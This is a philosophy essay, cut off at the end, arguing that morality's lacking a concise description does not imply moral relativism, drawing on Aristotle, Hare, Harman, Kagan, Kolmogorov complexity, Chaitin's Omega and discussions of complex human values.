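# Whether a morality that admits no concise description implies relativism

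## The claim, and what "concise" and "relative" mean

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Moral relativism, a long-standing position in metaethics, holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgment "is not absolute or universal" but relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group of people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Relativism*, 2004). "Polygamy is wrong" could then be true in one society and false in another. Most defenders of relativism support it by pointing out that societies differ deeply over right and wrong, and that reasoning seems unable to settle some of the differences.

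A less familiar argument starts from the shape of morality itself. Nobody has written down right and wrong in a few sentences that everyone else could accept, and some people conclude that there was never anything to write down except what each society happens to have made up. Their reasoning can take this form:

1. Morality has no concise description.
2. Whatever is objective has a concise description. (Disputed.)
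3. So morality is not objective.
4. So morality is relative. (Disputed.)

The premise that morality admits no concise description is quite plausible, though a utilitarian, who judges acts only by the happiness they produce, would reject it. In *Moral Argument*, Bennett imagines a speaker who defends a verdict with a principle of the form "all A actions are wrong". If A is a brief non-moral description, the listener can easily find an action that is A but that the speaker does not think wrong at all.

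Garnett, in *Is Morality Relative?*, describes how people get from there to relativism. "Do not steal" seems true for a shopper eyeing clothes but false for someone starving in the wilderness who finds a tin of beans in an empty cabin, and that looks like relativism. Garnett, a former relativist, replies that the case is evidence only against the idea that morality consists of simple rules. A narrower judgment, that one may take unwanted food to save oneself from starvation, could hold for anyone lost in the wilderness in any century. Garnett admits that even this judgment has exceptions and would need to be longer.

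The thought is very old. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle observes that fine and just things "differ and vary so much as to seem to rest on convention only", but he does not accept that they do. He says that goods vary in the same way, since wealth has destroyed some people and bravery others, and presumably nobody concludes that wealth does people good only by convention. (Aristotle only sets the two cases side by side; the translator has added, in brackets, the words that make the remark a rebuttal.) He draws a lesson about method, which is that claims in ethics hold usually but not always, and an educated person looks for as much exactness as the subject allows.

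In Book V, Aristotle divides political justice into a natural part and a legal part. Legal justice covers matters that were indifferent until somebody made a rule about them, such as setting a prisoner's ransom at one mina (a sum of silver) or requiring the sacrifice of a goat and not two sheep. He reports that some people think all justice is legal, because fire burns the same in Greece and in Persia while what is just changes. Aristotle grants that all human justice can change, but denies that all of it is legal. He points out that the right hand is stronger by nature, though everyone could become ambidextrous. So the fact that justice could be different doesn't show that it is mere convention. But the example gives no test for telling the natural part from the legal part, and Aristotle simply calls the difference evident.

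### Four properties that people run together

A description is concise when a person could state it, learn it and apply it as a handful of sentences. The rule for leap years is concise: every fourth year gets an extra day, except for those century years that 400 does not divide. Compressibility is a weaker property. A body of facts is compressible when it has some description shorter than the full list, however long that description may be. A phone compresses a photograph whenever it saves one, and the file still runs to millions of digits that nobody could learn. (Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, is the formal measure here.)

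A morality is codifiable when a finite set of principles is enough to derive its verdicts from non-moral facts. Income tax law works the same way. It may fill thousands of pages, but its rules determine the tax a household owes from plain facts about its earnings and children. Something is computable when a mechanical procedure gives the answer in every case. Past lottery draws are computable because a clerk with the records can look up the numbers for any week, although almost certainly no rule shorter than the records would produce them.

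Either of these properties can occur without the other. "Be kind" is concise but codifies nothing, since only someone who can already recognise kindness can use it to reach a verdict. Being able to state a principle also doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of "buy low and sell high", which explains what success on the stock market consists in but is useless as a guide to tomorrow's trades. The same article describes Holton's view that every moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Morality would then be uncodifiable even though it was entirely principled.

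The differences matter because the argument for relativism has to use one property throughout. If that property is conciseness, the argument needs the claim that whatever is objective has a concise description. That is hard to believe, since the coastline of Norway has no short description and its shape is not a matter of opinion. Someone could make the weaker claim that whatever is objective is at least compressible, or codifiable. But then the opening premise would have to be that morality is not compressible, or not codifiable, and the evidence would no longer be enough, because counterexamples like Bennett's show only that brief principles fail, not that long ones would.

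### Relativism, subjectivism, contingency and circumstance

The word "objective", like "concise", has no settled meaning. In *Relativism*, Kagan distinguishes two ordinary uses. A matter may count as objective because there are right and wrong answers about it, or because the answers do not depend on anyone's beliefs, reactions or attitudes. Facts about fashion are objective only in the first sense, since there are right answers about what is in fashion this year, but they depend wholly on people's tastes. Facts about chemistry are objective in both senses. Kagan adds that most relativists believe in moral facts of a sort, because they think it is a fact that a person ought to follow the code of his or her society.

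From here on, "relativism" means the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's or a person's, and that no standard is uniquely correct. Subjectivism is the view that moral truths depend on someone's attitudes. Suikkanen draws the distinction differently in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, where subjectivism makes right and wrong depend on an individual's attitudes and relativism makes them depend on a community's.

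Two examples from Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, show why the wider definition is useful. If "good" meant "Caesar approves of it", moral truth would depend entirely on one man's mind but would be the same for every speaker, so this would be subjectivism without relativism. Tallness is relative but not subjective. A man may be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, but nobody becomes tall because people think so.

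The last step of the argument, from "not objective" to "relative", fails in the Caesar example, at least where "objective" means independent of minds. It also fails for other reasons. As Garnett points out, most philosophers who deny that morality is objective are not relativists. Some are expressivists, who think moral statements express feelings and do not describe anything. Others are error theorists, who think people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective moral facts, but that no such facts exist.

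Something is contingent if it could have been otherwise, had evolution or history gone differently. Kagan notes that even if every actual society happened to accept the same moral code, this would still be an accident. Moral principles are therefore contingent for a relativist who ties morality to accepted codes. But being contingent does not make a principle true for some people and false for others, any more than Aristotle's ambidextrous population would show that right-handedness varies with the observer.

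The most common mistake is to confuse relativism with dependence on circumstances. Suppose the rule is that lying is wrong except to a murderer who asks where the victim is hiding. Then what one ought to say depends on who is at the door, but not on who is judging. People from different cultures who accept the rule and know the facts will reach the same verdict on the same lie. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman 1978) gives simpler cases that can be explained without relativism. Jack owes George ten dollars and Mary does not, because Jack borrowed the money. One ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, because everyone ought to drive on the side that law and custom require.

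Harman, who defends relativism, is careful to say what would count. One form of it, which he calls normative moral relativism, is true if there are two people, A and B, and a moral demand D such that:

- A is subject to D;
- B is not subject to D;
- B is subject to some moral demands;
- no demand on both of them accounts for the difference, given their situations.

He thinks that such pairs exist. His example is a demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals, which he thinks applies to typical middle-class Americans but, going by the philosopher Richard Brandt's account of Hopi morality, not to a typical Hopi. The example is disputable, but the present argument relies on the definition, which places no condition on the length of D. Harman also words the definition to allow for people who think that no moral demand is ultimate because each rests on another, and he notes that such people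 may or may not be relativists. The lack of a short list of first principles therefore doesn't settle whether relativism is true.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

People who find the argument persuasive often say that a morality without a simple core would be arbitrary. They may mean that nothing simpler or deeper explains why it is as it is. The charge of the electron is arbitrary in this sense, because physicists can measure it but cannot yet say why it has that value. They may instead mean that the morality holds only because someone chose it and could have chosen otherwise, like a ransom set at one mina. Neither sense implies the other, since nobody chose the electron's charge, and the size of the ransom is explained by the fact that somebody set it.

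In conversation, it is easy to slide from the claim that morality has no concise description to the claim that it is relative. Suppose someone asks why one may lie to a murderer but not to a creditor, and is told that the murderer would use the truth to kill. They ask why that outweighs honesty, and after a few more questions the answers run out, so someone calls the exception arbitrary. That may be true in the sense that no further reason is available. But someone then concludes that the exception is just what our society has settled on, and that another society could settle on something else. Only the double meaning of "arbitrary" supports that conclusion. The word can also mean that something was chosen, and a missing explanation does not show that anyone made a choice.

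A concise principle such as "Produce as much happiness as possible" would not have helped either, because someone who asks why happiness should count reaches the end of the answers sooner.

Arbitrariness in the sense of a missing reason can even serve as an objection to relativism. Harman considers the objection that if A is subject to a demand and B is not, "surely this cannot be an arbitrary fact", and a deeper principle that covers them both will explain the difference. He answers that the difference does have an explanation, but it need not be a moral one. It may be rational for A to accept the demand and not for B, because they start from different commitments.

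Relativists need not hold that morality is a matter of arbitrary choice. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, compares moral relativism with the relativity of motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the Palais de Chaillot and in motion relative to the Sun, and no one decided either fact. Stojanovic also argues that, contrary to a common belief, relativism need not make every moral claim true by some standard. A relativist may accept limits on which sets of norms are admissible, and those limits may rule out any that permit genocide.

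### Hare on universal and general principles

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare drew the distinction that bears most directly on length. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, calls a principle universal when it applies to everything of a certain kind and mentions no particular individual. Generality is the opposite of specificity and comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates it with three rules: "Always tell the truth" is more general than "Always give true evidence", which is more general than "Always give true evidence on oath". All of them are equally universal. Another example of Hare's, which van der Steen and Musschenga (1992), in *The issue of generality in ethics*, repeat, sets "Never kill people" beside a version with exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution. The longer principle is less general and exactly as universal.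 (The exception for adultery is a reminder that universal form does not make a principle a good one.)

Hare attributes people's desire for short principles to human psychology. If a principle is complex enough, nobody can state it in sentences of manageable length, though people may still learn it, just as they know how to do many things they cannot describe. If it is more complex still, they cannot learn it at all. A principle for daily use must also be general enough to fit new situations that resemble old ones. Hare compares doing without such principles to driving a car while deciding afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

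Simple principles conflict, however. Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river, but then a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. He settles such conflicts with what he calls critical thinking, whose principles "can be of unlimited specificity". In theory, one describes the whole situation without names, including how each action would affect everyone, and looks for a judgment one could accept in every precisely similar situation, whichever person's place one occupied. The resulting principle might be enormously long, but it would still bind anyone in those circumstances.

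Van der Steen and Musschenga object that Hare never gives a worked example of a critical principle. They add that a list of "all" the features of a situation makes no sense, so someone has to decide which features are relevant. This is a serious problem for critical thinking as a way of reaching decisions, but it weakens the logical point much less, because "on oath" is specific enough for that point.

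Hare's distinction shows where he and relativists disagree. It does not prove that morality is objective, and Hare himself did not believe in moral facts in any robust sense. He took moral judgments to be prescriptions, closer to commands than to descriptions. But he held that anyone who calls an act wrong must be prepared to say the same of every precisely similar act, whoever performs it. Harman writes that, as a relativist, he cannot accept that what would be wrong for him would be wrong for anyone else in a similar situation, because others may not accept the relevant parts of his morality. Hare and Harman disagree about whether a moral principle applies to people who do not accept it, and that question arises both for "Never kill people" and for a principle long enough to fill a library.

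## A table of random verdicts: what incompressibility shows

In the extreme case, a long principle has no pattern, and the only way to state it is to list its verdict on every situation. Suppose, as a simplification, that only ten features of an act ever matter morally, such as whether it breaks a promise, whether it causes pain, and whether the person affected has consented. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible situations. A complete morality gives each situation a verdict, 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". Written in a fixed order, these verdicts form a string of 1,024 binary digits, or bits.

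One way to fill in the table is to use the one-line rule that an act is wrong if it causes pain to someone who has not consented. That makes 256 of the situations wrong and the other 768 not wrong. Another way is to flip a coin for each situation. Breaking a promise might then be wrong by itself, permissible if it also causes pain, and wrong again if the victim is also left-handed.

Nobody's morality looks like the second table, but it is the most favorable case for the argument from "no concise description" to relativism. If a lack of pattern ever made verdicts relative, it would do so here, and it doesn't seem to. A relativist would hold that there are several tables, perhaps one for each society, and that none is uniquely correct. An opponent would hold that one table is correct whoever is judging, and could hold this about the coin-flip table as easily as about the other. A judge who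 disagreed with the coin-flip table's verdict on situation 613 would then be mistaken, although nobody could show this by reasoning from the other 1,023 verdicts.

Coin flips may seem an arbitrary source of verdicts, but an arbitrary source can still produce a simple pattern. A tyrant could decree the one-line rule, and a coin could in principle come up heads 1,024 times in a row.

### Kolmogorov complexity

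In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure how much pattern a string contains. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a string x, as a formula:

C(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x

Here U is a fixed computer that can run any program, p is a program, and |p| is the program's length in bits.

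Bédard gives the example of a sender who wants to transmit the first ten billion digits of pi. The digits look statistically random, so coding them one at a time takes about forty billion bits. But the sender could transmit the formula 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) with an instruction to calculate it, which takes a line or two.

No string has a complexity much greater than its length, because a program can always produce the string with the command "print" followed by the string. A table of 1,024 verdicts therefore has a complexity of at most a little over 1,024 bits, and a table that follows the one-line rule has far less.

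### Why most tables have no short description

Short descriptions are scarce for a simple reason, which is that there are not enough short programs to go round. Take strings of n bits, and ask how many of them have a program more than c bits shorter than they are. Such a program has fewer than n − c bits, and the number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the fraction with a program that short is less than 2^(n−c) / 2^n, or 1/2^c.

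With c = 20, fewer than one in a million of the possible tables of 1,024 verdicts has a description below 1,004 bits, a saving of about two per cent. A given percentage saving quickly becomes rarer as strings get longer. In an example from University of Edinburgh lecture slides (2025), at most about one in 2^800 one-megabyte strings can be shortened by 0.01 per cent, or 800 bits. For comparison, two people who each pick a proton at random from the observable universe have roughly a one in 2^272 chance of picking the same one.

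Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopedia, uses the counting argument to support the thesis that human values are complex. It gives the odds of compressing a 1,000-byte string to 990 bytes as "fewer than 1 in 1024". But ten bytes are 80 bits, and 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24, so the figure is evidently 10^24 with the superscript formatting lost. The misprint is easy to miss because 1,024 is 2^10, which would be correct if the string were shortened by ten bits.

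The corrected odds are overwhelming, but they apply only to a string picked at random. They give reason to expect that morality is incompressible only if morality resembles a random pick, and most things people care about do not. The Edinburgh slides note that images, videos and documents are extremely compressible because "humans are not interested in random noise". A companion article, Arbital's *Most complex things are not very compressible*, accepts that *Romeo and Juliet* is highly compressible compared with random strings of the same length, but says it would still be shocking if some tiny program turned out to print the play.

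The counting argument can fairly be used to show that if moral verdicts are as intricate as a play, it would take astonishing luck for a ten-word formula to generate them all. But it cannot establish that the verdicts are that intricate. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the failure of the short principles people have proposed.

### Compressible but far from concise

The real table of moral verdicts is almost certainly compressible, even if it is intricate. Causing pain counts against an act in most situations, and the colour of the victim's socks hardly ever matters. Regularities as crude as these shorten the table's description by many bits, but they are not enough to make a morality concise, as a larger example shows.

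Suppose that forty features matter instead of ten, which gives 2^40 situations, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose also that a description of one million bits generates all the verdicts. It is about a million times shorter than the table, and by the counting argument, fewer than one table in 2^1,000,000,000,000 can be compressed that much. Yet a million bits is 125,000 bytes, slightly less than the text of *Romeo and Juliet*. Nobody could state this morality in a few sentences, and few people could learn it by heart.

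So we can infer very little about how orderly a morality is from its not fitting into a few sentences. It would also be a mistake to infer order from a short description. The coin-flip table for ten features has no pattern, but it takes up only 128 bytes, about two lines of print.

A short program might not be a usable guide either. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a program of a hundred characters could take longer than the age of the universe to reach its first verdict. Morality would then have a very short description in the mathematical sense, but people would still have to make moral judgments without using it.

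### Changing the language

The length of a description depends on the language in which someone writes it. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V there is a constant b such that, for every string x,

|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ b.

The proof uses a translator. Suppose a Python program that can run any Lisp program is 100,000 bits long. Putting this translator in front of a Lisp description of a string turns it into a Python description, so the shortest Python description is at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest Lisp one. A translator in the other direction gives a similar limit on the shortest Lisp description. The same translators work for every string, so one constant is enough for all strings.

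A constant of this size hardly matters for very long strings. But morality is one particular body of verdicts, and the theorem guarantees much less for a single string. If we fix the string first and then choose the two languages, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything" (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

Daniel Franke raised this problem in a comment on *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Franke imagined a version of Lisp with a built-in command for printing Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from chaos theory. In that language the constants have a one-word description. Aaronson accepted this as a legitimate criticism of Kolmogorov complexity, but said that translating between real programming languages usually adds a constant of reasonable size.

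The same trick works for morality. If a language had a built-in command, RIGHT, that printed the whole correct table of verdicts, a person could state all of morality in one word. This does not break the invariance theorem, because a translator from that language into Python would have to contain the table, or some other description of it, so the length would only move from the description into the translator. The English sentence "Do what is right" is short in the same way, and has the same drawback as "Be kind".

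Only the length of the description depends on the language, so a relativist cannot infer from this result that morality is relative too. The definition of complexity starts from a given string and compares the programs that print it, so changing the language changes the programs but leaves every verdict the same. For example, German has one word, *Schadenfreude*, where English needs a phrase such as "pleasure at someone else's misfortune", but whether a man is enjoying his neighbour's misfortune does not depend on which language people use to describe him.

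The length of a description depends on the language used, which is a problem for the argument for relativism. The argument's second premise was that whatever is objective has a concise description. If that were true, the same morality would be objective in the language with the command RIGHT but not in Python. A defender could insist on a language with very few built-in commands and no moral ones. That would make the measure more stable, but the defender would still have to explain why a fact stops being objective when it takes too many characters to state in the chosen language.

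### Why it is hard to prove that no short description exists

The first premise, that morality has no concise description, is also harder to establish than it looks, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose there were such a program, a few million bits long. Someone could build it into a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. The whole program would be only a few million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the original program were longer, a number larger than a billion would give the same result.

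This is a mathematical version of Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself has fewer than twenty syllables.

In a related result, Chaitin proved that no consistent set of axioms can prove that a particular string's complexity is above a certain limit, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates the theorems of those axioms. Bédard supposes, for illustration, that the limit is 5,000 bits for ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. The great majority of 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but nobody could prove this from ZFC for even one of them.

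Five thousand bits are 625 characters, or about a hundred words. If Bédard's supposition is right, nobody could prove from the standard axioms that the morality with forty features needs a description longer than a paragraph. Proving that a short description exists could be much easier, since someone who found a short program would only have to run it and compare the results with the table.

It can still be reasonable to believe that morality has no concise description. Someone who has just flipped a coin 1,024 times can be almost certain, even without a proof, that the result has no description much shorter than itself. But the belief about morality rests on the failure of the principles people have tried so far, and a string can look random on every ordinary statistical test and still have a one-line formula, as the digits of pi do.

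The impossibility of calculating complexity also does not make it a matter of opinion. One of Aaronson's readers asked whether the complexity of Feigenbaum's constants had dropped when people learned how to calculate them. Aaronson answered that it had not, just as a large number does not become composite when someone first writes it down. The length of the shortest description of morality would likewise be the same whether or not anyone found it.

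### Chaitin's Omega

Mathematics contains a clear case of facts that are incompressible and do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, considers a computer that receives a program one bit at a time from the flips of a fair coin. Some programs eventually halt, while others run for ever. Omega is the probability that the computer halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

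The sum makes sense only if every program marks its own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. If a computer halted on just two programs, 10 and 001, its Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8, or .011 in binary. A general-purpose computer halts on infinitely many programs, and the binary digits of its Omega go on forever.

Once the programming language is chosen, every digit has a definite value, but no program much shorter than N bits can produce the first N digits. Someone who had those digits could run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halted. When the total reached the value given by the N digits, any program of up to N bits that was still running would never halt, because halting would push the total too high. The person could then collect the outputs of all the programs that had halted and find the first string that none of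 them printed. No program of up to N bits prints that string. But if a much shorter program could produce the N digits, adding these steps to it would give a program of under N bits that does print the string, which is the same contradiction as before.

The same limit applies to proofs. A theory with N bits of axioms can settle at most about N digits of Omega, and getting further digits in effect means adding them as new axioms. Chaitin describes the digits as "true for no reason (no reason simpler than they are)". They are arbitrary in the sense that nothing simpler explains them, but nobody chose them. The digits are also meaningful. According to Bédard, the first few thousand would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, because a short program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one.

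Omega also bears on the more familiar argument for relativism, which starts from disagreements that reasoning cannot settle. Chaitin wonders whether mathematicians who add new axioms might split into factions with contradictory ones. Suppose one faction adopts the axiom that the millionth digit of Omega is 0, and another that it is 1. Perhaps neither can ever prove its case, but one of them is wrong.

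Each digit of Omega depends only on which programs halt, so someone who denies that the digits are definite would have to say that for some programs there is no fact about whether they ever stop. That is hard to accept. Some mathematicians would still deny that a number nobody can calculate has definite digits. The French mathematician Émile Borel took this attitude in 1927 to a number of his own, whose digits would answer every yes-or-no question that anyone could ask in French.

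The other doubt is that Omega is itself relative, since its value depends on the programming language and no language is uniquely correct. A relativist can fairly say that morality works the same way, with definite verdicts once someone has fixed a moral code. Omega is therefore a counterexample to the inference from "incompressible" to "dependent on someone's attitudes", but not to relativism itself. Nor is Omega relative because it is incompressible, since the length of the shortest program that prints a thousand zeros also varies between languages, and a thousand zeros are highly compressible.

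### Do moral truths need reasons?

A more serious objection is that moral truths differ from digits. If an act is wrong, something makes it wrong, such as the pain it causes or the promise it breaks. If two acts differed only in that one took place on a Tuesday, it would be absurd to say that only that one was wrong. On this view, a table of coin flips could not be a morality, and Omega is a poor model for one.

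The objection has some force, but it confuses two kinds of reason. Drawing on Leibniz, Chaitin holds that a theory explains facts only if it is much simpler than they are, because any set of facts will fit some law if the law can be as complicated as we like. Leibniz gave the example of ink spattered on paper, where some equation always describes a curve through all the spots. By this strict standard, nothing explains the digits of Omega.

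An ordinary fact may explain why a particular act is wrong. A woman's promise to be somewhere can explain why it was wrong of her to stay at home, even if no short formula covers all the cases in which promises matter. Particularism concerns whether something can be a reason in one case without being a reason in every similar case. But requiring every wrong act to have some feature that makes it wrong does not by itself require the whole table to be compressible.

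If the objection is right, though, and moral truths need reasons of the stricter kind, then the coin-flip table contains no moral truths. That does not make its verdicts true relative to a society, because a society could not supply the missing pattern by adopting the table. The natural conclusion would be error theory about the table. Extending that conclusion to real moral judgments would take further argument, since they show a good deal of pattern.

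### How much of a morality is unexplained

Most moralities that people might actually hold fall somewhere between the one-line rule and the coin flips. A two-part description gives a way to say where. The first part describes a pattern, and the second supplies whatever the pattern leaves open. *Meaningful Information* expresses the shortest description of any string in this form, as a machine together with the input that makes the machine print the string. Another version, which Bédard sets as an exercise, uses a set A of strings that all fit the pattern:

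K(x) ≤ K(A) + log₂|A| + a constant.

K is Kolmogorov complexity for programs that mark their own end, and |A| is the number of strings in the set. The first term is the length of the pattern's description, and the second is the extra length needed to identify the right member of the set.

Suppose in the world with ten features the one-line rule gets every verdict right except 30, which seem to follow no pattern. The set A then contains every table that departs from the rule in exactly 30 places. There are about 2^192 of these, so identifying the right one takes about 192 bits. If describing the rule and the number of exceptions takes another 100 bits, the whole morality takes fewer than 300 bits instead of 1,024, and about two-thirds of the description is residue. For a typical table of coin flips, the pattern is empty and all 1,024 bits are residue.

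The split needs a condition, because otherwise anyone could move everything into the first part by choosing a set with only one member. Aaronson solves this by choosing the simplest set in which the string is a random member, meaning that no further pattern distinguishes it from the others.

Two equally complex moralities can differ in how much their parts explain. In the world with forty features, two moralities might each have a shortest description of a million bits, so that neither is concise. One is a long code of interlocking rules, each of which settles millions of cases. The other is a one-line rule with tens of thousands of exceptions that have nothing in common. There may be nothing simpler that explains the first morality's rules, but those rules explain an enormous number of verdicts, while each exception in the second explains no verdict but its own.

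A relativist could concede that the regular part of morality is objective and claim that only the residue is conventional. Aristotle's ransom of one mina seems to fit this proposal, since no general principle would yield that exact sum. But whether something is regular doesn't settle whether it is conventional, since the leap year rule is perfectly regular even though people introduced it by decree, and the digits of Omega are all residue even though nobody decreed them.

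## "Follow your society's code": a relativist morality in one sentence

Some forms of relativism can be stated about as briefly as any moral principle. "Everyone ought to conform to the code of their own society" is eleven words long, and it makes people's duties vary from place to place. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, treats relativism of this kind as a moral theory on a par with utilitarianism. Relativists of this kind think right and wrong depend on what people think, rather than on how much well-being an act produces, as utilitarians hold.

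If "follow your society's code" is the truth about morality, then morality has a concise description. An argument from "no concise description" to this kind of relativism therefore has a conclusion that contradicts its first premise. A relativist could reply that morality consists of the codes themselves, which are long, and that the one-sentence principle only describes how they apply. But the utilitarian principle is related in the same way to the enormous list of acts it forbids, and hardly anyone denies that utilitarianism is concise.

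### Moral facts that vary by society

The society's-code principle illustrates Kagan's point, in *Relativism*, that most relativists believe in moral facts of a sort. If a woman's society has a code that permits killing in self-defence, it is a fact that she may kill in self-defence, and anyone who denies it is mistaken. Kagan compares this with nutrition, where the right diet differs between someone short of calcium and someone who cannot digest lactose, but each can still get their own diet wrong.

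For this reason Kagan classes relativism as a kind of moral realism, though many philosophers reserve that term for the view that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. Other people believe that basic principles must hold at all places and times to count as moral, and they will say that the relativist has described something other than morality. Kagan sees little point in trying to settle the classification.

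The eleven words leave several questions open. A traveller might be bound by the code of the country she is visiting or by that of the society she belongs to, and Kagan suspects that most people drawn to relativism mean the second. An American Hindu who is also in the Mob belongs to three groups whose codes may conflict, and Kagan leaves that case unresolved. The members of a society also never agree on every detail of its code. Perhaps a code holds when enough people accept it, as the rules of Spanish grammar hold in Mexico without every speaker accepting every rule. A full statement of the principle would need a clause for each of these points, but it would probably still fit in a paragraph, because no clause would have to repeat the contents of any society's code.

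The serious difficulties with relativism would be the same if it took a thousand pages to state. Moral codes usually contain rules such as "white lies are permissible", without mentioning a society. If one code permits white lies and another forbids all lies, each makes a claim about everyone, and Kagan points out that relativism then makes both claims false. A relativist can avoid this by reading an unspoken "for us" into every rule, much as "to the left" has an unspoken point of view. But then no society can have a mistaken code, and two societies that seem to disagree about slavery are each talking only about their own members. A reformer who tells a slave-owning society that slavery is wrong says something false, though it may become true if she changes enough minds.

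### How a short source produces a long list

A list of everything the society's-code principle requires would be about as long as all the codes put together. Short computer programs can also have long and disorderly results, as the digits of pi show. Another example is Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram studied in the 1980s. It starts with a row of white cells that has a single black cell in it. Each cell in the next row is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

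- the cell above and to the left is black;
- the cell directly above, or the one above and to the right, or both, are black.

Starting from the original cell and going down, the column is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and the rest of the sequence also looks like coin flips. Filling in the table of 1,024 verdicts from this sequence would produce what looks like a morality with no pattern, although a line or two of code would generate all of it.

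A moral principle can take most of its detail from the world. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that a single first principle, to promote happiness, is compatible with many secondary rules, such as those against lying and theft. He observed that a traveller who has been told the destination may still use signposts on the way. Mill also thought that people go through life with rules that earlier generations learned from experience, just as sailors take an almanac to sea instead of working out the positions of the stars themselves.

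The mathematics of complexity allows for this. If a principle P, applied to the facts F, yields the verdicts V, then

K(V) ≤ K(P) + K(F) + a constant,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, as before. A principle of a few hundred bits can therefore yield verdicts with a complexity of many millions of bits, provided the facts are complicated enough. For Mill, the facts include which substances poison people and how far trade depends on trust. For the society's-code relativist, they include the whole content of each code.

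A long list of everyday rules is weak evidence that morality itself has no concise description. Both a utilitarian and someone who thinks the rules have no common source would expect such a list, the utilitarian because no single rule of thumb could cover debts, medicine and driving. The repeated failure of short principles is better evidence.

The same caution applies to evidence that societies differ in their basic principles. Anthropologists point to different sexual customs and ways of showing honour, but Kagan replies that these may be local expressions of the same principle, such as a requirement to show respect. He thinks we have much less evidence of differences in basic principles than people usually assume.

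### Complex values with simple results

Complex values can also lead to simple outcomes. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post on the web forum Less Wrong, Wei Dai accepts that the things humans care about do not reduce to one rule or a few, but denies that people who act on complex values must create a complex future.

Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human being and one more. He wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", an imaginary material that does nothing but experience pleasure, and he cares about this far more than about all his other goals. While he cannot do this, he behaves much like anyone else. But if he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up so simple that anyone who saw only the result would conclude he had cared about one thing, although his values are at least as complex as a human's.

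Something similar might be true of humans, because most human values do not seem to scale well with resources. Suppose ten of a person's values, such as friendship and good food, can each contribute at most 100 points, and an eleventh contributes one point for every star used. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the first ten together can add at most 1,000 points, about one hundred-millionth of the possible total. An AI that had only the eleventh value could therefore achieve almost everything the person wanted.

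As Dai notes, this works only if the values are added together. If the points for friendship multiply the points for stars, an AI that ignores friendship may score zero in total. Dai is unsure whether human values work this way, and adds that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes, just as Rule 30 is a simple rule that produces complex patterns.

A very short program may be able to pick out human values in all their complexity. Arbital describes one as a caveat to its thesis that AI builders have no such shortcut. The program might be a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, with only about a hundred states. It would re-run evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one similar enough to humanity. This would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and do terrible things to the simulated creatures, so Arbital limits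 its thesis to methods that are practicable and morally acceptable.

If such a program exists, human values have low Kolmogorov complexity. But the program would take far too long to run, so no one could use it to work out what they should do.

### What separates the principle from universalism

The evolutionary program and the society's-code principle are both short because they give instructions for finding a set of values without listing them. But a principle can refer to something local without being relativist. An example is the rule that everyone ought to drive on the side that law and custom require.

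Scanlon (1998), in *What we owe to each other*, develops this idea under the name of parametric universalism. On this view, moral principles are the same everywhere, but they contain parameters, which are blanks filled by local conditions, so people in different places can have different duties. Under Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, whether conduct is right depends on whether people could justify it to others on grounds that those others could not reasonably reject. What people can reasonably reject depends partly on how they live, and Scanlon believes this allows for most of the variation in moral requirements that relativists claim.

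*Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes a stricter universalism, in which the principles that hold for everybody also prescribe the same things for everybody. Parametric universalism keeps the single set of principles but doesn't require them to prescribe the same things for everybody.

Boghossian's *Relativism about Morality* gives an example similar to one of Scanlon's. A driver ought to stop for a stranded motorist in the middle of the night when nobody else is around, but she may drive on if she has an emergency of her own and plenty of friendly people are nearby. Customs can matter too, since whether to leave a tip depends on where the restaurant is. In these cases, as with the lie to the murderer, the same rule holds for everyone.

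The society's-code principle looks much the same when we write the two side by side:

- Parametric universalism: everyone in conditions C ought to do whatever the shared principles require in C.
- Society's code: everyone whose society accepts code M ought to do whatever M requires.

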